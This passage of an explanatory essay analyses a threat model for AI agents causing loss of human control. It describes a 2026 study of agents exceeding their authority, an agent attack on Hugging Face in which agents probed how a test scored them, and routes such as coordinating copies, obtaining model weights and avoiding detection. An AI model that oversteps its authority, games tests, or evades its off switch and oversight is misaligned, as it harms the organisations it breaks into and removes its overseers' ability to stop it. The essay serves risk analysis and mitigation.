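Nothing like this has happened. Some of the steps have occurred separately on a smaller scale, though, and others are conjecture:

| Step | What has happened | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The agents have wide access | People give agents browsers signed in to their accounts | Errand agents could get from there to critical systems |
| The model is able to misuse it | Agents have broken into real organisations | A model could take over well-defended infrastructure and keep control of it |
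| The model is disposed to misuse it | Agents have exceeded their authority to complete tasks | A model would pursue power across many tasks and users |
| Many copies act together | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face | Different users' errand agents would cooperate |
| Correction comes too late | OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in to its agents | People would be unable to stop the agents after noticing |

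The evidence about the model's disposition is the hardest to interpret, because an agent may exceed its authority without seeking power. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested five models on legitimate tasks in ten areas, such as reversing a faulty software release or restoring a cloud service. Every task had a permitted solution, yet agents still exceeded their authority, some models more often than others. Neither pressure to reach a goal nor an unsafe capability was enough to cause this on its own. The paper calls the result loss of control, but the overreach was far smaller than anything in Stix and colleagues' 12 scenarios.

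The attack on Hugging Face is more serious evidence. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who co-chairs a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

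The panel's immediate explanation for the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. However, its brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The agents were trying to find out how a test scored them, a far more limited goal than controlling a power grid.

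The company that runs the errand agents can stop every copy at once if they all depend on its servers. The agents could keep operating only if they obtained the model's weights and enough computers to run them, and Uuk and colleagues call the evidence that they could do this speculative. Companies have less control over models whose weights anyone can download.

A company will use its off switch only if it notices the problem. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that methods for detecting a loss of control have not kept up with AI's abilities. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out that researchers also don't yet know which combination of warning signs would distinguish an approaching loss of control from isolated failures in tests.

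A chain with this many steps can still be likely enough to matter if the earlier steps make the later ones more likely. Wide access already exists, so suppose that each of the other four steps has a 10% chance, given the ones before it. The whole chain then has a 1 in 10,000 chance. But a model that was able and disposed to misuse its access would probably also try to involve other copies and avoid detection. If that raised the chance of each of the last two steps to 50%, the chance of the whole chain would be 1 in 400. These numbers are invented, and changing one of them can greatly change the result.

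Restricting access blocks the first step in this chain of events. If the employee's agent had only a hotel search tool, it would have no access to work email or credentials. A misaligned model would have to find a flaw in the tool or persuade somebody to help, which is much harder than using a browser that is already signed in.

A catastrophe can start outside customer use. The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own hacking test, so limiting every customer to low-stakes tasks such as booking hotels would not have prevented it.
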